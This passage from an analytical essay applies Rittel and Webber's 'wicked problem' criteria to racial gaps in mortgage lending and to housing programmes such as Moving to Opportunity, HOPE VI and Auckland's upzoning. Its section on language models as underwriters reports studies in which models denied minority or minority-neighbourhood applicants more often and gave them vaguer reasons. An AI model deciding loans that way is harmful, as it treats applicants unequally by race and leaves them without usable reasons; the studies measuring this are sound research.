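Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fairness in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, found a partial way around this. They model a decision-maker who approves or denies applicants one at a time, but not how one decision affects a later application. They used a confidential version of the HMDA data covering 211.8 million applications filed between 2004 and 2023. They matched 39.3 million of the resulting loans to repayment records and counted a borrower as defaulting if any payment was 90 days late in the first 24 months.

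Elzayn and colleagues then looked for people who had applied to more than one lender. The records contain no names, so they used an algorithm to group applications that matched almost exactly. They checked the groups by looking for any in which two approved applications had both led to loans. Nobody can take out two first mortgages on the same home, so those applications must have come from different people. This happened rarely enough for them to estimate that more than 92 percent of the groups each came from a single applicant.

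Some of these applicants were denied by one lender but got a loan from another, so their repayment records show whether people a lender had rejected went on to repay. Among applicants who did not default, Black applicants were 6 percentage points less likely than white applicants to have had all their applications approved. Among those who defaulted, the gap was small, and around 15 percent of each group had received only approvals. This suggests that creditworthy Black applicants had a harder time getting approved. But among applicants with one denial and one approval, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, which could mean that lenders held them to a slightly lower standard or that lenders' models underestimated their risk. Elzayn and colleagues compared six definitions of fairness in all and reached markedly different conclusions depending on the definition.

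The method recovers some of the missing outcomes but not the most important ones, because everyone in this part of the study eventually got a mortgage. People whom every lender rejected, or who gave up after the first rejection, still have no repayment record, and they may differ a good deal from those who got a mortgage.

Two years is also a short test for a thirty-year mortgage. The gap in default rates between Black and white borrowers ranged from 2 to 13 percentage points during the study, and it widened sharply around the financial crisis of 2007–2008 and the pandemic of 2020. A lender who evaluated a model on loans from a calm year would have estimated a much lower risk to Black borrowers than one who used loans made just before the financial crisis.

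Criterion 4 is therefore too strong for one narrow question, whether approved borrowers miss payments in the first two years. It takes much longer to learn whether the mortgage left a family wealthier or its children better off, and housing researchers have better evidence on this than lenders do.

### Moving to Opportunity

In the 1990s the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) ran an experiment called Moving to Opportunity. Chetty, Hendren and Katz (2016), in *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children*, used tax records to follow its children into adulthood. Feld (2020), in slides with the same title, sets out the design. The participants were families in public housing in very poor parts of Baltimore, Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles and New York, where at least 40 percent of residents were poor. HUD assigned each family at random to one of three groups:

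- The first group received a voucher that it could use only in areas where fewer than 10 percent of residents were poor.
- The second received an ordinary housing voucher without this restriction.
- The control group received no additional support.

Random assignment addresses the problem that led Liu and colleagues to stop after one round. A recession affects families with and without vouchers alike, so even twenty years later researchers can attribute a sufficiently large difference between the groups to the vouchers without knowing everything else that happened.

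Early studies, from 2001 to 2011, found that adults who received vouchers had better health and felt better about their lives, but neither they nor the older children earned more than the control group. An official who judged the programme by earnings could reasonably have concluded that neighbourhoods made little difference.

A child who was four when the family moved in 1996 was only nine in 2001, so no evaluator could yet have measured that child's adult earnings. Chetty, Hendren and Katz later found that children who had moved before the age of 13 earned more as adults, went to college more often and were less likely to become single parents. Those who had moved as teenagers did slightly worse than the control group, perhaps because the move disrupted their lives. According to Opportunity Insights, a research group at Harvard, the gains declined steadily with the child's age at the move,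 with no clear age after which moving stopped helping.

The later studies still found little or no effect on adults' earnings, so they did not overturn the earlier ones. The early evaluators were right about adults, but it would have been a mistake to judge the whole programme by that finding. This is close to what Rittel and Webber feared, because a government that had to decide in 2005 would have had only the disappointing part of the evidence.

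### HOPE VI

HOPE VI was much more drastic. Between 1993 and 2010, HUD awarded grants to demolish and rebuild 262 run-down public housing projects, at a total cost of $17 billion in public and private money. The new developments mixed homes for low-income tenants with homes at market rents, and usually had fewer public housing units than before. In 2002 the National Housing Law Project called the programme "False HOPE", arguing that there was no strong evidence that richer neighbours helped poor tenants find work or do better at school.

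Chetty, Diamond and colleagues (2026) now provide such evidence in *Creating High-Opportunity Neighborhoods*. HUD did not choose the sites at random, so the researchers matched each rebuilt project to others of similar size, income and racial composition that HUD had not rebuilt. Incomes in the two groups had followed very similar trends before the grants. The results were much the same when the comparison group was projects whose grant applications had failed. The design is still weaker than random assignment, because the winning projects might have differed in unrecorded ways.

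Ten years after a grant, the programme had raised the average household income of adults in the rebuilt neighbourhoods by 45 percent relative to the matched ones, because people with higher incomes had moved in. Chetty, Diamond and colleagues also followed individuals, and found that the incomes of adults who had lived in the projects before the rebuilding did not change. A comparison of average incomes alone would have made the programme look very successful.

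The effects on children took longer to appear. Those who moved into the rebuilt public housing earned 16 percent more at around age 30 than children in the matched projects, and they were 17 percent more likely to attend college. Boys were 20 percent less likely to be in prison or jail. On average, these children had spent about five years in the rebuilt projects. To check whether the gains came from more ambitious families moving in, the researchers compared siblings who had lived there for different lengths of time and found similar effects.

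The two programmes had different effects on teenagers. A year in a rebuilt HOPE VI project benefited children about twice as much in adolescence as before the age of 12, whereas teenagers in Moving to Opportunity gained nothing from moving. The findings may be compatible, because a child who moves at five also spends adolescence in the new neighbourhood, while a teenager who moves has to leave friends and a school behind. But a city deciding whether to give priority to families with teenagers would get a different impression from each study.

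Whether the benefits exceed the costs also depends on the date of the evaluation. Chetty, Diamond and colleagues estimate that each year a family spends in a rebuilt home adds $24,900 to its children's lifetime earnings, and that each rebuilt home cost $168,200 in public money. The gain is at most $124,500 over the first five years, which is less than the cost, but reaches $218,800 over ten years. They predict a gain of $502,700 over thirty years if the benefits last, but nobody can check that prediction yet.

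These sums leave out most of the harm to the original tenants. Only 27.6 percent of the original households had returned to their old developments by 2014, although many would have left anyway, since most stays in public housing last less than five years. Earlier studies found that children displaced by the demolitions did better in the long run because their families moved to better neighbourhoods. Chetty, Diamond and colleagues acknowledge that a full accounting would also need to include lost friendships, tensions in the rebuilt neighbourhoods and the reduced supply of homes. Even a very long follow-up study cannot determine how many dollars of a newcomer's earnings make up for an old tenant's lost neighbours.

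Both programmes support the first half of criterion 4, that there is no immediate test. The results that now look most important came roughly two decades after the families moved, and for HOPE VI more than fifteen years after HUD awarded the last grant.

The second half, that there is no ultimate test, is harder to assess because somebody can always imagine a later consequence. Doctors still regard a good trial as a test of a medicine, even though a side effect might appear after forty years. The practical question is whether later studies keep changing the answer. Repeated studies have found that moving did not raise adults' earnings, and an official who waited for that finding to reverse would probably be wasting time. On narrow questions like this, repeated follow-ups can come close enough to an ultimate test. They help much less in judging a whole programme, because people still have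 to weigh children's earnings against displacement.

### Learning by trial and error

Criterion 5 does not hold for lending software. A lender can test a new model on old applications, run it alongside the current one without acting on its output, pilot it in a few branches, and restore the old version overnight if something goes wrong.

The software's decisions are harder to reverse. If a lender discovers in March that its model wrongly rejected a couple in February, it can invite them to apply again, but by then someone else may have bought the house. If prices rise by 5 percent while they look for another, a similar house costs $315,000 instead of $300,000. Wrongful approvals can be worse, because restoring the old model doesn't help a family that has already lost its home. A rejection is not always final, though. In the Philadelphia study, one lender denied some applicants whom another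 approved. Nobody knows how common this is, because the algorithm used to identify people who apply more than once finds only an unknown share of them.

Learning the missing outcomes also means losses for the lender and harm to some borrowers. Suppose the lender in the earlier example randomly picks 400 applicants it would normally reject, each with an estimated 75 percent chance of repaying, and lends to them. If the estimate is right, about 300 will repay and 100 will default. The lender will lose about $2 million and learn the true repayment rate to within roughly four percentage points. With the score changes that Liu and colleagues assumed, the borrowers' credit scores will rise by almost 19 points on average. But the 100 or so families who default will be worse off, partly because the lender wanted information.

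Valdrighi and colleagues note that learning through random decisions can raise ethical concerns, giving the example of a court that decides bail by tossing a coin. A mortgage trial seems easier to defend, since it offers people a loan they would not otherwise get and are free to refuse. But it would still harm some of them, so criterion 5 still partly applies to lending.

The housing experiment Moving to Opportunity is a direct counterexample to part of the criterion. Gosciak and colleagues quote Rittel and Webber as writing that "there is no opportunity to learn by trial-and-error" and that every attempt "counts significantly". HUD did learn by trial when it gave vouchers to some families and not to others. The results give officials good reason to offer vouchers to families while the children are young. The control group had little cause for complaint, because vouchers are so scarce that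 most eligible families go without one anyway. Lenders cannot justify a lottery this way because loans are less scarce.

The experiment also supports the claim that every attempt counts. Teenagers who moved did slightly worse than they would have if their families had stayed, and by the time researchers knew this, those teenagers were adults, so the lesson benefits only later families. Randomised trials therefore limit criterion 5 without refuting it, because a government can learn from its attempts but the people who took part cannot go back and choose again.

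Trials are also easier for some policies than for others. HUD could hand out vouchers one family at a time, and a lender could do the same with help for down payments. But nobody can assign half the households in a neighbourhood to live beside a new freeway and the other half to live in the same place without it. HOPE VI was an intermediate case. HUD chose the winning projects in a competition, and 43 percent of applicants never received a grant. If HUD had instead held a lottery among equally run-down projects, researchers would have had firmer evidence about the effects on children and less need to search for matching projects afterwards. Tenants of the winning projects still could not have had the demolition undone.

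## Studies of mortgage records: competing explanations of the racial gap

Lenders do not approve mortgages at random, so researchers who want to know why Black applicants fare worse rely mainly on records of past decisions. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) cites figures for conventional home purchase loans, which are those without government insurance. In 2023, lenders denied 16.6 percent of Black applicants for these loans, 12.0 percent of Hispanic white applicants, 9.0 percent of Asian applicants and 5.8 percent of non-Hispanic white applicants.

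Under criterion 9, the explanation people choose for the racial gap in lending determines the remedy, and under criterion 8, the gap is a symptom of another problem. Researchers have proposed at least five explanations, and each implies that a different party should fix the gap.

| Explanation | Remedy it suggests | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders treat applicants differently by race | Stricter enforcement and less discretion for loan officers | Regulators and lenders |
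| Applicants differ in risk factors that researchers cannot see | Help with debts, savings and credit, with lending rules left alone | Public programmes and borrowers |
| Thin credit files hide good borrowers | Rent and bank account data in credit scoring | Credit bureaus, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac |
| The model predicts badly for some groups | A different model | Lenders' data scientists |
| Past discrimination left Black families with less wealth | Down-payment help or reparations | Governments |

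One rejected application rarely shows which explanation is right. WCCB Charlotte's *The Secret Bias Hidden In Mortgage-Approval Algorithms* describes a couple who had high credit scores, each earned roughly six figures and had saved more than the down payment. In August 2019, two days before they were due to sign, their loan officer told them that the deal would not close. One of them suspected an algorithm, but the same facts would fit several of the explanations in the table. Researchers therefore compare large numbers of applications.

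### Lender bias and missing risk factors

In 2018 the journalist Emmanuel Martinez reported that lenders in Philadelphia were almost three times as likely to deny Black applicants as white applicants with similar finances. The industry objected that the analysis left out the debt-to-income ratio, the loan-to-value ratio and the credit score, none of which was public at the time. In 2019 the federal government began to release the two ratios, and Martinez then repeated the analysis for The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology.

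*How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data* (Martinez, August 2021) analyzed about 2.4 million applications for conventional loans from 2019. Its regression included 17 variables, among them race, income, debt-to-income ratio, loan-to-value ratio and type of lender. Lenders were 1.8 times as likely to deny Black applicants as white applicants who matched them on the other variables. The figure was 1.7 for Native American applicants, 1.5 for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants and 1.4 for Latino applicants. In Chicago, it was 2.5 for Black applicants.

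The industry's trade group, the Mortgage Bankers Association (MBA), replied that Martinez had still left out credit scores and credit history. Lenders report the scores to the government, which withholds them from the public for privacy reasons. Rittel and Webber describe this kind of exchange under criterion 9, where supporters of an explanation find a reason to keep it when evidence goes against it. Lenders had named three missing variables, and when accounting for two of them did not remove the gap, the lenders relied on the third.

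The objection was still reasonable. Suppose a lender denies 5 percent of applicants with high credit scores and 25 percent of those with low scores, whatever their race. If 15 percent of white applicants and 35 percent of Black applicants have low scores, the lender will deny 8 percent of white applicants and 12 percent of Black applicants. An analyst without the scores would find that the lender was 1.5 times as likely to deny Black applicants as white applicants, even though it treated applicants with the same score alike.

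In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) used confidential HMDA data that included credit scores. The data covered nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019, all of which had gone through one of the main automated underwriting systems. Lenders denied 18 percent of Black applicants and 8 percent of white applicants, a gap of about 9 percentage points before rounding. Among applicants with the same automated recommendation, the gap was 4.3 points. It fell to 2 points among those who also had similar credit scores, debts, down payments and incomes and had applied to the same lender. The remaining gaps were 1 point for Hispanic applicants and 1.4 points for Asian applicants.

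The lenders' third variable therefore explained much of the gap, as they had said it would. Bhutta and colleagues compare their unexplained gap of 2 points with one of about 8 points in a well-known study of lending in the early 1990s, which used similarly detailed files. They attribute the decline to better compliance with fair lending law.

Bhutta and colleagues also doubt that the last 2 percentage points are all due to bias. The underwriting systems cannot use race, but they were still 1.5 percentage points less likely to recommend Black applicants than white applicants with the same recorded finances. The systems must have used information that the HMDA data leave out, such as cash reserves. The researchers then measured how strict each of the 100 largest lenders was with white applicants. The strictest lenders tended to have the largest unexplained gaps for Black applicants (a correlation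 of 0.63), while the most lenient had almost none. Differences in risk that the data leave out would produce this pattern, because a strict lender turns away more of the riskier applicants.

Bias could also produce this pattern. When a lender demands more documents, its staff have more chances to help some applicants and not others. Bhutta and colleagues found that lenders often attributed the extra denials to an "incomplete application" or problems with verification, especially for Hispanic and Asian applicants. They also found that minority borrowers reported poorer service. If unequal help with paperwork is part of the cause, the remedy is better service from loan officers, and a new risk model would not address it.

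### Interest rates

Lenders can also discriminate in what they charge. *Consumer Lending Discrimination in the Fintech Era*, a 2019 working paper by Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, studied loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guarantee. The two companies set the price of credit risk and bear the losses from default, so lenders have little reason to charge some borrowers more for risk beyond that price. Latino and Black borrowers nevertheless paid 7.9 basis points (0.079 percentage points) more on purchase loans and 3.6 more on refinancing. On a $200,000 loan, 7.9 basis points add about $158 to the first year's interest. Together, these borrowers paid an extra $765 million a year.

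The same research suggested that software removed discrimination in loan approvals but not in pricing. According to *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, lenders who met applicants in person rejected minority applicants about 6 percent more often than comparable white ones, while algorithmic lenders rejected both equally often. The researchers estimated that loan officers rejected between 740,000 and 1.3 million minority applicants from 2009 to 2015 because of discrimination.

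Later studies suggest that the price gap is small, but they have not settled whether automation reduces biased denials. In the 2018–2019 data, Bhutta and colleagues found unexplained rate gaps of only 1 basis point for Black borrowers and 2 for Hispanic borrowers. They also found that unexplained denials were, if anything, more common at online lenders, and they point out that earlier estimates of denial gaps did not control for credit scores. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, a more recent paper, finds that when humans make the decisions, gaps in access to loans persist even within the same bank and loan officer, while gaps in cost are nearly zero. Automated underwriting is associated with smaller gaps in access and slightly larger gaps in cost.

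### Thin credit files

Controlling for a credit score treats the score as an equally good measure for everyone. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, tested this assumption with TransUnion credit reports on 50 million people. To include applicants whom mortgage lenders had rejected, they checked whether those people later defaulted on other debts, such as car loans. Credit scores predicted default 7 to 9 percent less well for minority or low-income mortgage applicants than for others.

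A noisy score can harm a good borrower even if it is right on average. Suppose creditworthiness has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in two groups, with higher values better. The lender sees only a score *s*, which is true creditworthiness plus random noise with standard deviation *n*. If both follow a normal distribution, as Blattner and Nelson assume, the lender's best estimate is

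*s* ÷ (1 + *n*²).

Blattner and Nelson estimated that the noise was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants, so let the noise *n* be 0.5 in one group and 1.1 in the other. For two applicants who both score 2, the lender's estimates are then 1.6 and 0.9. If it lends only to people with estimates above 1, it approves the first and rejects the second. This is sensible, because an excellent score in the second group is more often a fluke. More noise also raises the estimates for people with bad scores, since a score of −2 becomes −0.9 instead of −1.6. The net effect on a group therefore depends on the lender's threshold. In their model of the US market, giving all applicants equally precise scores would raise minority approvals and cut the gap in approval rates by up to half.

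They also tested whether the scoring model caused the difference in accuracy. Neither training a separate model for each group nor giving minority borrowers more weight in training narrowed it much. The composition of people's credit files explained about half of it. Some applicants had few loans, short histories, past defaults or only one kind of debt, and changing the model cannot supply information that was never recorded.

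The obvious remedy is to record more about applicants' finances. Rent is most tenants' largest regular payment, and a bank account shows whether income is steady and whether any is left at the end of the month. Fannie Mae's underwriting software now considers rent history, which it did not in 2018 and 2019. It also assesses cash flow, but only when no borrower on the application has a credit score, according to Bhutta and colleagues. That rule helps people with no score more than people with a thin file and a low score.

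Blattner and Nelson's estimate is an upper limit for this remedy, because they set the noise equal and did not test any particular new data. Rent records would do little about the half of the accuracy gap that file composition does not explain. These records could also hurt renters who have trouble paying on time, if lenders count missed payments as well as on-time ones.

### The choice of model

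Studies that attribute the gap to the prediction model disagree even about which groups it harms. The best-known work on machine learning in mortgage lending is by Andreas Fuster and colleagues. Bhutta and colleagues cite the 2022 version for the finding that more sophisticated prediction could slightly reduce gaps in denials, whereas Blattner and Nelson had cited a 2020 version as a warning that it could lower approval rates for disadvantaged groups. The safest reading is that a more flexible model will do little to close the gap.

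In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) found a model that erred in Black borrowers' favour. They obtained data on 79,251 unsecured personal loans that an online platform made in 2019, including every variable the platform used to set prices. These were not mortgages, but no public mortgage dataset is as complete. Their test compares the profitability of loans to different groups. If a lender prices each loan accurately for its risk, profits should be about equal across groups, and a group that brings in unusually high profits is probably paying too much.

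Loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers returned between 8.3 and 8.8 percent a year, and loans to Black borrowers 7.7 percent. Loans to men returned 8.3 percent and loans to women 9.1 percent. Black borrowers and men were among the riskiest groups, and the platform had aimed for higher returns from them, so it was not accepting lower returns in exchange for lower risk. Coots and colleagues could not see the platform's own risk scores, so they trained a model on the same variables without race or gender. It underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and overestimated that of women.

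Adding race and gender to the model would correct both errors, but it would be illegal and would raise the price of credit for Black borrowers. An analyst who blames the lending gap on an inaccurate model could therefore propose a remedy that widens the gap. This is consistent with Blattner and Nelson's finding that adding race did little for accuracy, because they measured how well a score separates good borrowers from bad ones within a group. Coots and colleagues checked whether a model's estimates were too high or too low for the group as a whole.

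What a model is trained to predict also matters. Zou and Khern-am-nuai (2022), in *AI and Housing Discrimination*, trained an ordinary machine-learning model on about 2.9 million HMDA decisions from 2019. Like the New York models that Hays and colleagues retrained, it learned to imitate lenders' past decisions rather than to predict repayment. It reproduced and widened the gap between Black and other applicants. A model designed to be fair narrowed the gap but, by their estimates, left Black applicants, white applicants and lenders all worse off. The public data they used lack credit scores, so some of what they call bias may be unrecorded risk.

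### Language models as underwriters

Since 2024, researchers have also tested general-purpose language models on loan applications. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) took real applications from the HMDA data, varied the applicant's race and credit score, and asked the models for an approval decision and an interest rate. In the August 2025 version, they report similar patterns in eight models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. With their main model, GPT-4 Turbo, a Black applicant needed a credit score about 52 points higher than an otherwise identical white applicant's to have the same chance of approval. The gap in approval rates was 8.5 percentage points at average credit scores and 13.3 percentage points at low ones.

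Omitted risk factors cannot explain the gap here, as they might in the lending records, because the researchers wrote the applications and changed only the applicant's race. When they simply told the model to "use no bias", the gap in approvals disappeared and the gap in interest rates fell from 35 basis points to 14.

Agarwal and colleagues had much less success with instructions. They left race out of the applications and varied the neighbourhood. Each of their 8,373 pairs presented one real application twice, first with details of its actual census tract, where many residents were Black, Hispanic or Asian, and then with those of a mostly white tract with similar incomes in the same metropolitan area. Three of the four models denied the first version significantly more often. The largest gap was in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7 percent of applications from mainly Hispanic tracts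 and 34.0 percent of the same applications with details of a mostly white tract. Instructions to ignore neighbourhood demographics did not reliably narrow the gap, and some anti-bias instructions widened it.

The four models are small, open and far weaker than the leading systems of 2026. The sample contained only applications that real lenders had denied. The prompts also stated the percentage of minority residents in the tract, which the established underwriting systems may not use. A lender could remove this source of bias by deleting a line from the prompt. Removing names, addresses and other clues to race from applicants' documents would be harder, and Bowen and colleagues found disparities when they signalled race through names and cities alone.

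Agarwal and colleagues also looked at the reasons the models gave for denials. US lenders choose from nine standard reasons, such as too much debt or insufficient cash. When a model denied both versions of an application, it usually listed more reasons for the one from the minority tract. This was true even of Mistral-7B, which showed almost no gap in its decisions. Criterion 9 applies here to a single family, because the reason given for a denial affects what the family can do next. An applicant denied for too much debt can pay some off before trying again, and one denied because of the property can look for another house, but one whose denial letter lists only "other" has no indication of what to change. Anti-bias instructions widened the gap in how often the models gave that reason.

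### Unequal wealth and reparative algorithms

In *Beyond Fairness*, So, Lohia and colleagues (2022) think most of this research starts too late. In 2019 the median white household had $184,000 in wealth and the median Black household $23,000, and they attribute much of the difference to a century of housing discrimination. Like Green, they argue that even perfect predictions would not remove the disparity. They propose "reparative algorithms", which estimate what it would take to redress such harm.

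The researchers trained a model on the 2020 HMDA data to predict who would get a conventional loan at a prime interest rate. It predicted that 41,830 Black applicants would not get one. For each of them, the researchers calculated how much the loan-to-value or debt-to-income ratio would have to fall for the prediction to change. For example, if a couple wants to borrow $285,000 for a $300,000 house and the prediction changes at a loan-to-value ratio of 80 percent, they need another $45,000 for the down payment. On average, the applicants needed $41,256 towards the down payment and $205 a month towards their debts. The down-payment help would have cost $891 million in total. For 2,802 applicants, no change in either ratio was enough to change the prediction.

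Governments can use this to check their own programmes. Evanston, Illinois, offered $25,000 for housing costs to eligible Black residents who had lived there between 1919 and 1968, or whose ancestors had. In the surrounding county, that sum would have reversed the decision for only 27 percent of the Black applicants the model had rejected for a prime conventional loan.

The estimates are rough because the data contain no credit scores and So and colleagues count only people who applied, although such a programme would attract new applicants. The model learned from past correlations, so a larger down payment might change its prediction without changing a lender's decision. Approval also does not ensure that a family can keep up the payments. The biggest objection is to the programme's aim, since taxpayers could accept every figure and still deny that they owe anyone a down payment.

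### Whether the choice of explanation is arbitrary

Rittel and Webber wrote that the choice of explanation for a wicked problem is "arbitrary in the logical sense", meaning that no crucial test can pick out the correct one. In strict logic they are right, but the same is true of science, so the lack of such a test doesn't by itself make a problem wicked. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never refutes a hypothesis in isolation, since a physicist can always blame some other assumption, such as the assumption that the instruments work.

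The history of the mortgage studies counts against the stronger claim that evidence cannot constrain the choice of explanation. Lenders attributed the gap to credit scores, which seemed like an excuse, but researchers with the scores could test that explanation. When Bhutta and colleagues did, most of the gap disappeared, which shows that an explanation can serve someone's interests and still be correct.

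On this evidence, stricter enforcement would probably not close most of the gap, at least for applications that reach a decision. If regulators had made every lender treat applicants with the same recorded finances identically in 2018 and 2019, the gap between Black and white denial rates would have fallen from about 9 percentage points to about 7. Removing race from the software is not enough either. The automated systems were already blind to race, and the gap would still have been about 9 points if lenders had followed their recommendations exactly.

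These explanations can overlap, so the findings can't be added up as if each explanation accounted for a separate part of the gap. Blattner and Nelson study errors in credit scores, while Bhutta and colleagues take the same scores as given. If past discrimination in jobs or housing lowers an applicant's score and the score leads to a denial, an analyst can still truthfully say that the score explains the denial. Criterion 8 therefore affects criterion 9, because a researcher who chooses which variables to hold constant also chooses the level at which to look for causes.

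Data cannot determine which differences between applicants a study should hold constant. Bhutta and colleagues hold credit scores constant because they are testing whether lenders break the law against disparate treatment. They acknowledge that differences in risk may themselves result from discrimination elsewhere. So and colleagues object to treating low wealth as a given. The two teams could agree on every number in both papers and still disagree about whether a lender that rejects a poor applicant has acted unfairly. This disagreement about responsibility is what remains of criterion 9, and it is much narrower than Rittel and Webber's claim.

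### Computerisation and the case for small steps

Rittel and Webber's example of a low-level fix that backfires is computerising an office procedure, because technical polish reinforces existing patterns and makes later changes more expensive, and the people who control the information gain power and may resist reform. They added that members of an organisation tend to see problems on a level below their own, so a police chief asked about the problems of the police is likely to demand better hardware. A bank's data scientist asked about fair lending might similarly request a better model.

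Credit scoring supports part of this warning. Blattner and Nelson describe a loop they call "credit score hysteresis," in which people who are refused credit build up less of a record, so their next score is less reliable and lenders may refuse them again. A scoring system that uses only credit files will keep the loop going, however efficient it is. Banks also tend not to control the software. Agarwal and colleagues cite a survey in which 38 percent of mortgage lenders used AI in 2024, and 63 percent of those relied on products from other companies. A lender that wants a different standard may first have to persuade its supplier, and perhaps Fannie Mae.

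But software can also be easier to change than people. When Fannie Mae added rent history to its system, every lender using the system gained access to the new rule, whereas retraining thousands of loan officers could have taken years. Unexplained denials of Black applicants fell from about 8 percentage points to 2 as automated underwriting spread. Enforcement also improved in those decades, so nobody knows how much of the decline is due to computers, but we would not expect such a decline if computerisation had locked in the loan officers' old habits. The slow part of the rent reform was getting it accepted by federal agencies, which Gosciak and colleagues say resisted it for a long time. Computers seem to have entrenched the official definition of a good borrower more than the prejudices of the loan officers who used to apply it.

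The political scientist Charles Lindblom defended the small steps that Rittel and Webber distrusted. In Gosciak and colleagues' summary, Lindblom's incrementalism treats policymaking as trial and error, where a series of modest changes may eventually lead to the right approach. One advantage is that people can agree on a step without agreeing on what explains the racial gap. A regulator who suspects lenders of bias, a banker who blames hidden risk factors and a campaigner who blames unequal wealth could all accept rent payments as evidence of an applicant's reliability.

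The loop in credit records also strengthens the case for small steps, because an improvement at any point in it can lead to others. Suppose 100 extra loans to people with thin credit files help them build better records, which lead to 30 more approvals, which in turn lead to 9 more, and so on. The total is 100 ÷ (1 − 0.3), or about 143 loans. The 30 percent is invented, but any positive figure gives a total above 100 if the borrowers repay. If many of them default, their records get worse and fewer approvals follow.

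Small steps can leave the larger cause untouched. Counting rent might get the couple with the $300,000 house a better score, but it would not give them $45,000 for a down payment. Rittel and Webber would also worry that officials who have improved the score will feel less pressure to address wealth. This is possible, though none of these studies tests it. A government can also pay for down payments while credit bureaus collect rent records. The objection is strongest when a small step uses up the money or political support that a larger one needs.

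Affordable housing has similar chains of cause and effect, and So and colleagues traced one over more than seventy years. They compared neighbourhoods that the Home Owners' Loan Corporation had graded "hazardous" in the 1930s with better-graded ones within 15 kilometres, weighting them to be as similar as possible in 1940. Homes in the "hazardous" areas were worth less in every decade up to 2016. The gap narrowed somewhat in the 1970s and again in the 2000s, then widened sharply after the foreclosure crisis. So and colleagues could not rule out other differences between the areas, and they treat the grades as a record of how officials and estate agents saw a place rather than as the sole cause of its decline. An official who sees cheap, run-down homes there today could treat the buildings as the problem and repair them, or treat them as a symptom of decades of withheld investment. Repairs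 help current residents sooner, but if they raise rents while residents still have little wealth, some families may have to leave.

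## Housing policy evaluations, and whether results transfer

Governments have tried most tools for making housing cheaper many times, in cities with very different land prices and rules. The results are a good test of Rittel and Webber's criterion 7, that every wicked problem is essentially unique. They concluded that no principle of solution would fit a whole class of such problems. If they were right, officials in Sydney can learn little from what happened in Auckland.

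### Auckland

In 2016 Auckland, the largest city in New Zealand, upzoned about three-quarters of its residential land. Builders could now put up terraced houses and flats where the rules had allowed only low-density housing. No other city had upzoned so large a share of its land, according to Royal Society Te Apārangi's *Will upzoning deliver housing affordability for everyone?*

Comparing construction in the upzoned areas with construction elsewhere would exaggerate the reform's effect if some builders had only moved from one to the other. Suppose builders put up 5,000 homes a year in each of two parts of a city before the reform, then 8,000 in the upzoned part and 3,000 in the rest afterward. The gap between the two parts is 5,000 homes a year, but the city gains only 1,000. Greenaway-McGrevy and Phillips (2023), in *The Impact of Upzoning on Housing Construction in Auckland*, allowed for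 such shifts. They estimated that the reform led to extra construction equal to 5.07 percent of the city's homes, which roughly doubled the rate of building.

Greenaway-McGrevy's *Can zoning reform increase housing construction?* also uses a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other places chosen to resemble Auckland before the reform. By this comparison, upzoning roughly doubled permits per person within five years. The comparison covers the whole city, so construction that shifts from one part of Auckland to another doesn't distort the result. However, it assumes that without the reform, Auckland's permits per person would have kept pace with those of the places in the mix.

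The economists Cameron Murray and Tim Helm argue in Fresh Economic Thinking's *The Auckland myth* that the original study's method is flawed and that the data contradict its finding. Donovan replies in a review for the New Zealand research institute Motu that they misunderstood the method, and that the evidence of more building and lower rents is "remarkably robust". Accounts also differ on the size of the original estimate. In a document sent to the parliament of New South Wales, the campaign group Save Greater Sydney (2024) puts it at 21,000 extra approvals, or 4 percent more homes, over five years.

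Two methods with different weaknesses gave similar results, so the evidence favours a substantial effect. But Greenaway-McGrevy wrote or co-wrote both studies, and both count permits, some of which never become homes.

Auckland's municipal governments had also merged before the reform, and in *Causes and Consequences of Zoning Reform in Auckland*, Greenaway-McGrevy describes the merger as an important precursor. Most American metropolitan areas are divided among dozens of councils, and no single council could upzone three-quarters of the region.

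### Why the same rule produces homes in one city and not in another

Chicago upzoned on a much smaller scale, allowing denser building near railway stations in 2013 and 2015. Yonah Freemark compared the affected plots with similar ones and found no increase in building permits over five years. The prices of existing homes near the stations rose, presumably because buyers were paying for the right to build more later.

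Land values may explain much of the difference between the two cities. Suppose an old house is worth $600,000, and a new rule allows four townhouses on its plot. Each townhouse costs $330,000 to build, including the builder's normal profit, and sells for $500,000. The builder can then pay up to 4 × $170,000 = $680,000 for the plot, so the owner sells and the city gains three homes. If home prices are 10 percent lower but building costs are the same, each townhouse sells for $450,000 and the builder can offer only $480,000. The old house is still worth $540,000, so the owner doesn't sell to the builder and the reform adds no homes on that plot.

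Larger American reforms also seem to work slowly. Gyourko (2026), in *Thinking About the Growing Housing Affordability Problem*, cites two recent studies, of Chicago and New York, in which upzoning increases building space by no more than 10 to 15 percent over several decades. Redevelopment is expensive in dense cities because builders often have to buy and demolish valuable buildings first. Gyourko notes that suburbs might respond differently.

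Minneapolis is a more encouraging case, but its results are harder to interpret. The city dropped parking requirements, allowed larger apartment buildings along main roads and, in 2020, ended zoning that permitted only single-family houses. According to the Pew Charitable Trusts, the city's housing stock grew by 12 percent from 2017 to 2022 while rents rose by 1 percent. In the rest of Minnesota, the stock grew by 4 percent and rents rose by 14 percent. However, the pandemic and the unrest of 2020 probably reduced demand for city apartments, so the added housing may not explain the whole difference in rents. Most of the new homes were in large apartment buildings, so allowing up to three homes on a single-family plot, the change that attracted the most attention, contributed little.

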